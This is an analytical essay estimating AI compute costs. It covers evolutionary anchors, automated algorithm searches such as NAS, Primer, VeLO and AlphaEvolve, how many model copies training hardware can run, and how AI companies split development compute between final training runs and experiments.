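Cotra's figure covers only the computation inside animals' nervous systems. Sempere objected that rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the world the animals live in. The extra computation depends almost entirely on the details of the simulation. The video game *Minecraft* needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Running one such world for 10¹⁶ seconds would add 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is negligible next to Cotra's 10⁴¹. Running a separate world for each of the 10²¹ animals would add 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, about 50 million times Cotra's figure.

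Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected objections like this one and found estimates as high as 10⁶⁰ FLOP, for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. They also estimated an upper bound themselves from the sunlight that has reached the Earth. Assuming that living things turned this energy into computation as efficiently as a human body does, they got about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, which is close to Cotra's figure. They point out that critics often confuse the computation evolution took with the computation people would need to simulate it. Evolution didn't have to compute its environment, so the compute for simulating one belongs only in the second calculation.

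Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had already given a more basic reason for caution in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They pointed out that every intelligent species will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however unlikely that was, so we can't infer from our own existence whether evolution usually succeeds or the Earth was extraordinarily lucky. If only one planet in a million with animals like ours ever produced human-level intelligence, a search on this scale would need a million attempts on average, and the expected compute would be 10⁴⁷ FLOP instead of 10⁴¹. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that other evidence, such as cases where similar abilities evolved independently, rules out many particular ways in which intelligence might be exceedingly hard to evolve, but not the general possibility.

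The same paper gives reasons why 10⁴¹ may be far more than an engineer would need. Natural selection favoured whatever helped animals leave descendants, and a bigger brain often didn't, because it uses more energy and takes longer to mature. A lot of selection went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and lethal mutations kept recurring. An engineer could select directly for intelligence, using tests of steadily increasing difficulty, and skip most of this.

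Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much compute that would save, but they thought it might be 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Cutting Cotra's total by 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10³⁶ FLOP, the equivalent of a trillion human lifetimes of thought. Cutting it by 25 leaves 10¹⁶ FLOP, or ten seconds of one person's thought, which is implausibly little for a search that has to produce a human-level mind.

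## What does it cost when a computer searches for the algorithm?

The estimates for evolution differ by many factors of ten because nobody can measure what evolution computed. The compute used by a search run on a computer is easier to measure. The algorithm it finds also runs on a computer, so comparing the two doesn't depend on a guess about the brain's compute. The figures below leave out the work people do to decide what to search and to write the search program.

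### Trying every program

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a way to search through all possible programs. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide, introduces the idea with two algorithms that solve the same problem. Somebody who doesn't know which is faster can run both at half speed and stop when either finishes. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone.

Levin's universal search does the same with every program. There are infinitely many, so they can't all get equal shares of the computer's time. A program of l bits gets a share of 2^(−l), which halves with each extra bit.

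*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) sets out a version of Levin search that works in rounds. Each round has a budget of t steps, and t doubles each round. The computer runs every program of up to log₂ t bits, shortest first, for at most t × 2^(−l) steps, where l is the program's length in bits. It stops when a program gives a correct answer.

Suppose a program that solves the problem has n bits and takes s steps to run and check. It gets its s steps once t reaches 2^n × s. All the earlier rounds together take less time than the last one, so

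search cost ≤ about 2 × 2^n × s

For a 30-bit program that runs in 1,024 steps, the search takes about 2.2 × 10¹² steps. A computer doing 10¹⁰ steps a second needs 220 seconds to find the program and a ten-millionth of a second to run it once. The search therefore takes about two billion times as much compute as the run.

But 30 bits is less than four characters of text. Each extra bit doubles the search, so an 80-bit program, or ten characters, would take the same computer about 8 billion years. Levin's theorem guarantees only that the factor 2^n stays the same as the problem instances get larger. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022), Levin pointed out that this notion of optimal search ignores constant factors, and inferred that people must have built-in, efficient ways of guessing.

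The method also needs a quick way to check a program's output, because an arbitrary program can output anything, as *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* explains. Checking a new way to build AI usually means training a model and measuring how good it is, which can take hours or weeks.

### Why real searches cost less

The factor 2^n applies when the only prior knowledge is that short programs are worth trying first. *The New AI* gives a more general factor, 1/P(p), where P(p) is the share of time the search gives to program p. If prior knowledge justifies giving the right program a thousandth of the time, the search takes about a thousand times as much compute as running and checking that program.

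In the 30-bit example, a searcher who already knows 20 of the bits has only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities left, so the search takes 0.2 milliseconds instead of 220 seconds. Structure in the problem can also shrink the search. If the program consists of two 15-bit halves and the searcher can test each half separately, there are 2 × 2¹⁵ = 65,536 possibilities instead of a billion.

Rejecting candidates early in a test reduces the average compute spent on each one, but not the number of candidates. If the first 1% of a test is enough to reject 99 candidates in every 100, the average candidate takes about 2% of the compute of a full test.

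### Searching for network designs

A neural network's *architecture* is the arrangement of its layers and connections. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le automated the choice of architecture in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A controller network proposed designs. The computer trained each design on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and used the resulting accuracy to improve the controller's next proposals.

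The search trained 12,800 designs, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that includes the H100). *AutoML* (2019), a survey of the field, says it took 28 days, or 61 years on one GPU. The best design misclassified 3.65% of the test images. One human design had an error of 3.74% and ran slightly slower than it, and another had an error of 3.46%, so the search roughly matched human designers.

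In a second experiment, the controller searched for a component of a language model. It tried 15,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possibilities, or one in four trillion. The result still predicted text better than the previous best design on a small benchmark, and was more than twice as fast.

Later searches on CIFAR-10 needed far less time:

| Search | GPU-hours | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, 2016 | 537,600 | 3.65% |
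| NASNet, 2017 | 48,000 | 2.65% |
| ENAS, 2018 | about 10 | 2.89% |
| Dong and Yang, 2019 | 4 | 2.82% |

NASNet, from *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), searched for small blocks that people then stacked to make a full network. Much of the network's accuracy came from this choice of what to search. When the researchers picked designs at random from the same set, the best was only a little over one percentage point less accurate than the best from the guided search.

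ENAS reduced the compute needed to test candidate designs. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) treated every candidate as part of one large network, so that a new candidate could reuse parameters already trained. They put the saving at a factor of 1,000. In *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours*, Dong and Yang (2019) adjusted the choice between designs with the same kind of algorithm that trains the network, so the search didn't have to sample thousands of separate designs.

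The table overstates the progress somewhat, because later GPUs were faster. The errors aren't fully comparable either, because NASNet's 2.65% depends on a training trick called cutout. Without cutout, the same design had an error of 3.41%. Still, the compute needed for a search fell by a factor of at least a thousand in about two years, with little loss of quality.

### How many uses repay a search?

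On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the biggest NASNet matched the accuracy of the best human design with 23.8 billion multiply-adds per image instead of 42.3 billion. A multiply-add is two FLOP, so NASNet saves 3.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP on each image. The search ran on P100 GPUs, which have a top speed of about 10¹³ FLOP/s. If they reached half of that,

48,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 8.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

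8.6 × 10²⁰ ÷ 3.7 × 10¹⁰ = 2.3 × 10¹⁰ images

After about 23 billion images, the search has therefore saved as much compute as it used. A service that classifies a billion photographs a day would reach that number in just over three weeks.

The answer is very different when one use of the result is a whole training run. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) searched for a version of the Transformer that needs less compute to train. The search took about 2.14 × 10²¹ FLOP. In the paper's comparison, a large training run took 2.96 × 10²² FLOP with the ordinary Transformer, and Primer saved 1.98 × 10²² FLOP of that, more than nine times the compute used in the search. With the same proportional saving, any run that would otherwise take more than about 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP would save more compute than the search used.

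The search for Primer took only about a fifth as much compute as the large run that used it, which took 9.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Primer is therefore a clear exception to the pattern that finding a method takes more compute than using it once.

The search needed little compute because it tested about 25,000 candidates on a small scale and dropped the weaker ones early. These shortcuts reduced the compute by a factor of 21, as calculated by So and colleagues. They also started the search from copies of the Transformer. Of random programs of the same length, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. Most of Primer's gain came from two simple changes, which readers of the paper can now make without a search.

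An earlier search produced the Evolved Transformer, which *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) describes as about 1.3 times faster than the original Transformer at equal quality, compared with 4.2 times for Primer. Even so, using the Evolved Transformer in one chatbot, Meena, saved Google about 15 times the energy used in the search, according to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). The same paper found that a widely cited earlier estimate of the search's energy use, made by outsiders, was too high by a factor of nearly 100.

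### Learning how to train

An *optimizer* is the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters during training. Adam, which people designed, has been the standard optimizer for years. VeLO is a small neural network that does the same job. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained it by having it train a huge variety of other networks and repeatedly adjusting it to improve those networks' final results.

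Training VeLO took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's own AI chip), or roughly ten times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 small tasks, each of which takes under an hour on one chip. On about half of them, VeLO needed less than a quarter as many steps as Adam, even after the researchers had tuned Adam's learning rate (the size of its adjustments).

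A fourfold speed-up saves at most 45 minutes on a task that takes an hour. The search took about 2.9 million TPU-hours, so VeLO would have to be used on nearly four million such tasks to save as much compute as the search used. VeLO also needs no tuning. If the user would otherwise have tried 15 learning rates, as Metz and colleagues did for Adam, about 200,000 tasks would be enough. Neither figure includes the extra calculation VeLO does at each step.

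The savings from using VeLO on large models would offset the compute spent training it much sooner, but *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that VeLO failed on models with more than 600 million parameters. The paper's own optimizer took 4.5 GPU-hours to train, while VeLO took about 650,000 times as many chip-hours. The new optimizer learned only from classifying images of 8 × 8 pixels, yet it worked on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than anything in its training. When used to train an image classifier on ImageNet, it reached VeLO's final result in about half as many steps.

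Moudgil and colleagues reduced the compute needed to train Celo2 by updating it every 50 steps, whereas VeLO had to finish an entire training run before each update. They also held the overall size of Celo2's adjustments fixed, which kept it stable on larger models. Other recent work has used similar amounts of compute. The five optimizers in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) each took 3 to 6.5 hours to train on one H100.

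But Celo2 solves an easier problem than VeLO did, because the user still has to choose a learning rate. Moudgil and colleagues tried seven in their tests. VeLO sets its own learning rate, although *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) notes that the user has to tell it the number of training steps in advance. Celo2 also borrows a step from Muon, a human-designed optimizer from 2024. It does about as well as Muon on language models, so the gain over the best human design is small.

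### Searching for a reinforcement-learning rule

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards. A learning rule determines how the agent changes after each experience. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues described DiscoRL, a method that discovers such rules automatically. A "teacher" network takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and sets targets for the agent to move towards. The search adjusts the teacher so that the agents it trains earn more reward. On Google DeepMind's *disco rl* page, the researchers suggest that automated methods may lead the design of these algorithms in future.

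One of the rules, Disco103, took 60 hours to find on 2,048 TPU cores. Another, Disco57, took about 34 billion steps of play across 57 Atari games. That is as much play as training 171 agents for 200 million steps each, the longest any agent trained during the search. Finding the rule therefore took at most a few hundred times as much experience as training one agent with it. The ratio in compute is higher, because the search also has to calculate how to change the rule.

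Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, tried the same method with only 616 GPU-hours and 225 million steps, about 150 times fewer than Disco57. Random neural networks supplied the training games. The search found a rule that beat the untrained teacher on all 26 test games but did worse than DQN, a standard human-designed algorithm, on all six of the games made by people. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the average scores were −185 for the untrained teacher, 47 for GREMLIN, 94 for Disco103 and 188 for DQN.

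So cutting the budget hasn't yet worked here as it did for optimizers. Gaspard made only one attempt and doesn't know whether the rule fell short because the search was too brief or because the random games were too similar.

### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

Most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The schoolbook method needs eight multiplications to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven. Applied recursively, it multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications.

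In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for better methods into a game for an AI called AlphaTensor. A player who finishes in 47 moves has found a method with 47 multiplications. There are more than 10¹² possible moves at each turn, so trying them all is impractical. It is hard to find the moves that solve a given position but easy to construct a position from a list of moves, so the researchers generated five million solved examples for AlphaTensor to learn from. They also rewrote the problem in about 100,000 equivalent ways, since a solution to any of them solves the original.

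Training took a week, with 1,600 copies of the program playing on TPUs while another 64 TPU cores did the learning. If each copy had its own chip, the copies used about 270,000 chip-hours. Running the resulting algorithm once takes a few hundred operations at most, so the search took very roughly 10²⁰ times as much compute as a single run.

AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications, a saving of 4%, but it works only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1. The saving grows if a programmer splits larger matrices into blocks and applies the method repeatedly, but halving the number of multiplications takes 17 levels of splitting and matrices with 17 billion rows. AlphaTensor was more useful when the researchers rewarded it for speed on a particular chip. *Better Algorithms through Faster Math*, in Communications of the ACM, reports gains of up to 20%.

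Its successor, AlphaEvolve, uses Google's Gemini language models to propose changes to a program. Another program tests each version, and the best ones become the basis for the next proposals. Each task takes hundreds or thousands of proposals, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices that uses 48 multiplications and works for ordinary and complex numbers. It also made one of the routines used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These two figures imply that the routine took up only about 5% of the training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved.

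Google hasn't published the compute used in this search, but we can work out how much it could have used and still saved compute overall. On a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a 1% saving is 10²³ FLOP, or about 56,000 hours on an H100 at half its top speed. If the search tried 1,000 versions, it would save more compute than it used within one run as long as each version took less than 56 H100-hours to write and test. Timing a routine like this normally takes seconds or minutes, so the search almost certainly used far less compute than it saved.

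AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so its 1% cut to Gemini's training time is a small real example of Good's loop, but a saving that small hardly speeds up the next round. One such saving a week would cut training time by about 40% in a year. Google DeepMind says the work took days of automated experiments, compared with weeks for human experts, so a weekly pace is conceivable. However, the routines that are easy to improve would run out.

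The gains may be larger for code that people have worked less hard to optimize. Google Cloud, which offers AlphaEvolve to other companies, says that the payments company Klarna used the tool to double its training speed.

### Is the cost a property of the problem?

The compute used in the first successful search is a poor guide to how much later searches will need. The amount fell by a factor of a thousand or more for network designs, and by several hundred thousand for optimizers, although Celo2 leaves more to the user. In Levin's terms, a search takes at least as much compute as running and checking the right program once, and may take 2^n times as much. Where it falls in that range depends on what the searcher already knows.

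Some of the reduction came from better search methods, such as sharing parameters between candidates, and some came from earlier research. Nobody could have built Celo2 the same way in 2022, because Muon didn't exist yet. Its 4.5 GPU-hours therefore measure only the compute needed for the next improvement, not the earlier work it relied on.

A language model can reduce the number of candidates a search needs to try, because it has learned from a great deal of existing code and research. AlphaEvolve makes hundreds or thousands of proposals per task, while Zoph and Le tried 12,800 designs and Primer tried 25,000. The problems are too different for a strict comparison, but we would expect a better P(p) to reduce the number of candidates.

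Better guesses don't reduce the compute needed for each test, though. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to lower the known limit on how fast the work of multiplying matrices must grow with their size. Testing each version of the program took about five hours on one GPU, so a thousand versions would take about 5,000 GPU-hours, however quickly the language model wrote them. A developer can replace a slow test with a smaller, faster one only if the results carry over to full size. Celo2's training on tiny images carried over to a model a million times larger, but VeLO's training used far more compute and didn't carry over to models above 600 million parameters. If the only reliable test is to train a large model, each guess requires a training run, so even a very good guesser needs a lot of compute.

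## How does training one model compare with running it, and how many copies does that allow?

Two rules of thumb give the ratio of training compute to running compute for a large language model, and the number of copies that the training hardware can run afterward.

### The two rules

When a language model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters therefore does about 2N FLOP per token. Some models use only part of the network for each token, and for these N counts only the parameters used, called *active* parameters.

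Training starts with the same calculation, called a forward pass. The computer then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* puts this backward pass at about twice the compute of the forward pass, or 4N FLOP, which makes 6N per token in all. For D training tokens, this gives

training compute = 6ND

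running compute = 2N for each token

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

Training a model on D tokens therefore takes as much compute as running it for 3D tokens.

Epoch AI puts the training data for a modern language model at roughly 10 trillion (10¹³) tokens. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as use, so it takes as much compute in total as 30 trillion tokens of use. One copy writing 10 tokens a second would take 95,000 years to produce that many. In early 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was generating about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 130 billion tokens, so reaching 30 trillion would take about 230 days. Dean estimated OpenAI's average for 2024 at about 2 trillion tokens a day, including users' input. At that rate, reaching 30 trillion would take 15 days.

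The ratio of training compute to running compute rises with scale. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* found that, for language models published since 2012, the compute for a single inference is usually close to the square root of the training compute. This follows from the two rules if developers increase N and D in proportion. A model with 100 times the training compute then has ten times as many parameters, so each token takes ten times as much compute and the ratio is ten times as high.

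### From tokens to copies

Suppose training took T seconds. The hardware then did 6ND ÷ T FLOP every second. At 2N FLOP per token, the same hardware can run the model at

(6ND ÷ T) ÷ 2N = 3D/T tokens per second

Training a model takes about three times as much compute per token as running it. The hardware that trains a model on 10¹³ tokens in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) could therefore run it at about 3.9 million tokens a second. If each copy works at 10 tokens a second, that is enough for about 390,000 copies.

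The number of copies that the training chips can run doesn't depend on the model's size. Training a model with 100 billion parameters in 90 days takes about 1,900 H100s running at 40% of their top speed, and training one with a trillion parameters in the same time takes about 19,000. Either group of chips can run 390,000 copies of the model it trained.

Ten tokens a second is roughly human speed. *Why we need more compute for inference*, a deeplearning.ai letter, estimates that people read at about 6 tokens a second. Dean equates 500 words a second with 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that people think at 10 words, or about 13 tokens, a second.

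Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* mentions a ratio that looks much lower because it counts instances rather than copies. An instance is one set of parameters loaded into memory, and it can work on hundreds of separate conversations at once, each of which counts as a copy here. Developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs, and each instance needs a few dozen GPUs to run, which suggests about a thousand instances.

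### Correcting the figure

Chips usually do much less useful arithmetic per second when running a model than when training it, but the 3D/T formula assumes they do the same amount. A model writes its tokens one after another, and for each new token the chips have to fetch the parameters from memory again. Working on many conversations at once lets them share each fetch, but Dean still assumed that OpenAI's chips averaged only 10% of their top speed when serving users in 2024, against 40% in training. Those figures reduce the estimate from 390,000 copies to 96,000.

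Newer hardware is reducing this penalty. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) compares chips by their memory and the connections between chips, as well as by FLOP/s. Using that measure, Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its compute grew only 2.6-fold.

Long contexts reduce the number of copies that fit in memory, because the computer stores intermediate results for everything each copy has read and written. On the imagined 2027 chip in Dean's forecast, loading a model with 10 trillion parameters leaves 11 terabytes for these results. That is enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of context each, but only 44 with 200,000 tokens each, which is a modest amount for an agent working through a large body of code. The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis says operators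 cope by moving stored results to slower, cheaper memory. It also says agents' requests repeat a lot of earlier text, so the computer can reuse much of what it has stored.

The compute a copy of a reasoning model needs depends on whether the 10 tokens a second include its thinking. If they do, no correction is needed, since people also think before they write. But if all 10 are finished work and the copy writes eight tokens of reasoning for each of them, a ratio Dean used for OpenAI's staff in 2024, it needs nine times as much compute.

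| Assumption | Copies |
|---|---|
| 3D/T, with no corrections | 390,000 |
| Chips reach 10% of top speed when running, 40% in training | 96,000 |
| Eight tokens of reasoning for each token of finished work | 43,000 |
| Both corrections | 11,000 |

Even 11,000 copies would be a large research staff. Because they can work nights and weekends, they would work as many hours as 45,000 full-time employees.

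Reinforcement learning breaks the 6ND rule, because the model writes its own attempts at a task and then learns from some of them. D therefore no longer measures the whole of training. The more general formula uses the total training compute, C:

C ÷ (2N × T) tokens per second

The number of copies rises if reinforcement learning uses more chips, but stays the same if it keeps the same chips busy for longer, because training compute and training time then grow in proportion. Dean expected post-training, most of it reinforcement learning, to grow from 40% of the compute in training runs in 2024 to 95% by late 2027.

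Reinforcement learning can also make a smaller model match a larger one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests, using rough figures, that with the new reasoning methods a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match one with $200 million of pre-training. If the developer shrinks parameters and training data by the same factor, the smaller model has about a third as many parameters. Training it takes about a tenth of the hardware, which can then run about a third as many copies as before. But the company still has the other nine-tenths, so it can run about three times as many copies on all its chips. The extra reasoning tokens may cancel out this gain.

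A developer can also train a small model on far more data than would be efficient if only training compute mattered. Epoch AI calculates that using about 16 times as much training compute in this way can cut running compute to a fifth, which makes D about 80 times as large. If training still takes 90 days, the training hardware can run about 80 times as many copies, because there is 16 times as much hardware and each copy needs a fifth of the compute.

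### Trading training compute for running compute

Extra data is one of several ways to use more compute in training and less in running, or the reverse, while keeping performance the same. *Trading off compute in training and inference* estimates how far some of them go:

| Method | Training compute | Running compute |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more data | 16 times more | 5 times less |
| Pruning | 5 times more | 10 times less |
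| Many attempts, answers hard to check | 10 times less | 28 times more |
| Many attempts, answers easy to check | 1,000 times less | 1,000,000 times more |

Pruning means deleting the parameters closest to zero and training the rest again, usually over several rounds. The last row applies to tasks where the model can make a huge number of attempts and keep one that succeeds, such as writing a program that has to pass automatic tests. Few tasks are that easy to check. Combining methods might save a factor of 100 to 1,000, but methods that work in similar ways add little to each other.

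More recent results for reasoning models fit these estimates. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. One group of models needed 111,300 tokens to reach a score of 70%, and models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. The increase in FLOP is probably smaller than 14-fold, since models with less training compute tend to have fewer parameters and so use less compute per token.

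Because training a model with more compute can reduce the compute needed to run it, companies have a reason to use similar amounts for each. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for running. If ten times as much training lets it run the model with a tenth of the compute, it can serve the same users with 10 units of each, or 20 in total instead of 101. An equal split is best when the exchange is one for one, as in this example, and the best amounts stay within a factor of ten of each other unless the exchange rate is extremely lopsided.

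This complicates the count of copies, because the first AI able to do a researcher's job might be a fairly small model that reasons at great length. If it took a tenth of a larger model's training compute but 28 times its running compute, a company could have it sooner, but the chips that could run 390,000 copies of the larger model would run only 14,000 of the smaller one. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that the effects of using more inference compute depend on whether companies use it to serve customers or as part of training. If a company used it in training, it could train its next model on the results of the reasoning, and that model might then do the same work with less reasoning.

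### How fast running costs have fallen

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

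Other estimates vary a lot. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* estimates the fall at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about 3-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance.

Prices are an imperfect measure of compute, because they also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. According to Barnett's source, compute per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Dividing Roodman and Bye's 13-fold price fall by 1.3 leaves a tenfold fall, which reflects better models, more efficient ways of running them and lower profit margins. If the compute needed to run a model fell by only half that factor, or fivefold, hardware that runs 390,000 copies could run nearly two million equally capable copies a year later.

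Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached level of performance also falls fastest at the start, by 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for an ability nobody else offers. If part of the early drop instead comes from using less compute, companies may be able to run few copies of the first human-level AI when it arrives, but many more within months.

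### Why a high training cost may speed up takeoff

Zoellner took the large amount of resources needed to develop AI as evidence for a slow takeoff, and a commenter replied that the hardware used to develop an AI could run it very fast. The same hardware could instead run many copies at human speed, so the company that trains the first human-level AI has a large workforce as soon as training ends, without recruiting or educating anyone.

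Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg made an early version of this argument in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). If hardware keeps improving while researchers search for the right software, computers will be cheap and plentiful by the time they find it. The first human-level program could then immediately run in many copies or at high speed, so a longer search would lead to a more abrupt change. In their version, hardware is plentiful because the software came late, so the argument doesn't depend on training taking a lot of compute.

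Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, drew the conclusion from training itself in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He estimated that the compute used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. A training total of 10³⁰ FLOP and copies that use 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, for example, give

10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 300 million

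That is over 3,000 times the 95,000 copy-years in the worked example, mainly because 10³⁰ FLOP is more than 10,000 times the compute needed to train a model with a trillion parameters on 10¹³ tokens. The rapid progress of current models suggests that human-level AI will need far less training compute than 10³⁰ FLOP. If so, the initial workforce of AI copies will also be smaller.

In Dean's forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario, a single company, the leading developer, uses 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. A table in the same forecast gives lower numbers for the last quarter of that year, with 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second. Together, those copies would produce about 40% as many tokens.

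Even the lower figure is equivalent to 26 million copies at 10 tokens a second, far above the 390,000 in the worked example. Most of the difference comes from how much hardware the imagined company has compared with the size of its model. It uses the equivalent of three million H100s for training runs, and better algorithms have shrunk its best model to 2 trillion parameters. At 30% of top speed, the training hardware could produce

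9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s ÷ (4 × 10¹² FLOP per token) ≈ 225 million tokens a second

or 58 times the rate in the worked example. The 600,000 copies run on other chips, which Dean expects to be specialised for inference. By the 2N rule they need about 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is the full top speed of the million H100-equivalents that make up the 6%. Dean assumes less precise arithmetic, which lets chips do more operations a second, so this is possible, but it leaves little room for the low utilization that is common today.

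Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, offer a check that doesn't rely on superintelligence or the 2N rule. They started from forecasts of how much high-speed memory manufacturers will ship from 2025 to 2027, worked out how many AI chips that allows, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. The chips could run 33 to 167 million of today's best agents nonstop, matching the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the total is about 1.9 billion agents. If one company had 15–20% of this hardware and used 6% of its share for AI researchers, as Dean expects, it could run 300,000 to 2 million of the best agents. A million copies is therefore a reasonable estimate, but the 50-fold speed needs further advances.

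More compute also brings more than a proportional gain, according to Epoch AI. A company with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies, and it can also put twice as much compute into training, which makes each copy better at its work. If output is proportional to running compute I and to training compute T_c raised to a power c,

output ∝ I × T_c^c

then doubling both multiplies output by 2^(1+c). Epoch AI thinks c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty, so twice the compute gives about four times the output. This holds only over a limited range, because at some point more training stops making a model much better at a given task.

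For now, a copy is worth less than an employee on many tasks. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six leading models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its staff's work. None met its standard for employees, according to its page of recent work. The argument from many copies applies in full only once a model passes a similar test for AI research.

### Who gets the chips, and what extra copies add

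A company that has just trained the best model also has customers who want to use it. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that developers were already running into usage limits in 2026. Any chip the company uses to run an AI researcher is therefore one it could use to serve paying customers.

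Li and Bye calculate that using a fifth of the hardware in their estimate to serve customers at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. At the same prices, 6% of the compute of a company with a fifth of the hardware would earn roughly $160 to $320 billion a year. The company would lose less than that by running copies on this compute instead, because so much extra supply would push prices down. It might accept the loss if it expected the copies to produce a much better model. Dean's imagined company accepts this loss and cuts the share of its compute that serves customers from 33% in 2024 to 13% in late 2027.

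AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Dean gives experiments 35% of the company's compute in late 2027. He keeps the share for running the researchers at 6% because by then the company has plenty of labour but too little compute for experiments.

Extra copies also add less and less to research. Epoch AI's formula assumes that doubling the number of copies doubles the output. That is reasonable for answering customers' questions but doubtful for research, because copies of the same model are likely to have the same ideas and duplicate each other's work. If research output grows only with the square root of the number of copies, 390,000 copies produce about 625 times as much as one.

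Dean's numbers imply a steep loss of this kind. In the scenario, 300,000 copies of a superhuman coder work at about 20 times human speed in early 2027, but they make AI research only four times as fast. By the end of the year, research is 2,000 times as fast, with only twice as many copies, each running nearly twice as fast as before. Almost all of that gain comes from the copies being far more capable, so the forecast depends much more on how quickly AI improves than on how many copies the company can run.

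## How much of AI companies' development compute goes on experiments?

At the three companies with published estimates, the final training runs of released models accounted for between a tenth and a quarter of spending on development compute. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. AI systems trying to improve AI would need compute for the same kinds of work, in addition to the compute needed to run them.

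### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and about $2 billion to serving users. Final training runs cost roughly $500 million, a tenth of the research and development spending.

These totals come from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. The reports listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was "amortized", or spread over several years' accounts, so it is only part of what OpenAI spent on research compute. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion.

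The $3 billion reported for training must cover more than OpenAI's final training runs. If those took $500 million, the other $2.5 billion went on other training, presumably including trial runs and models that OpenAI didn't release. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch AI added the two together. Much of the $3 billion probably paid for finding a method, so it is a poor guide to the cost of applying a known one. Using the reported split unchanged in a model of AI progress would set experiments at a quarter of development compute, rather than nine-tenths.

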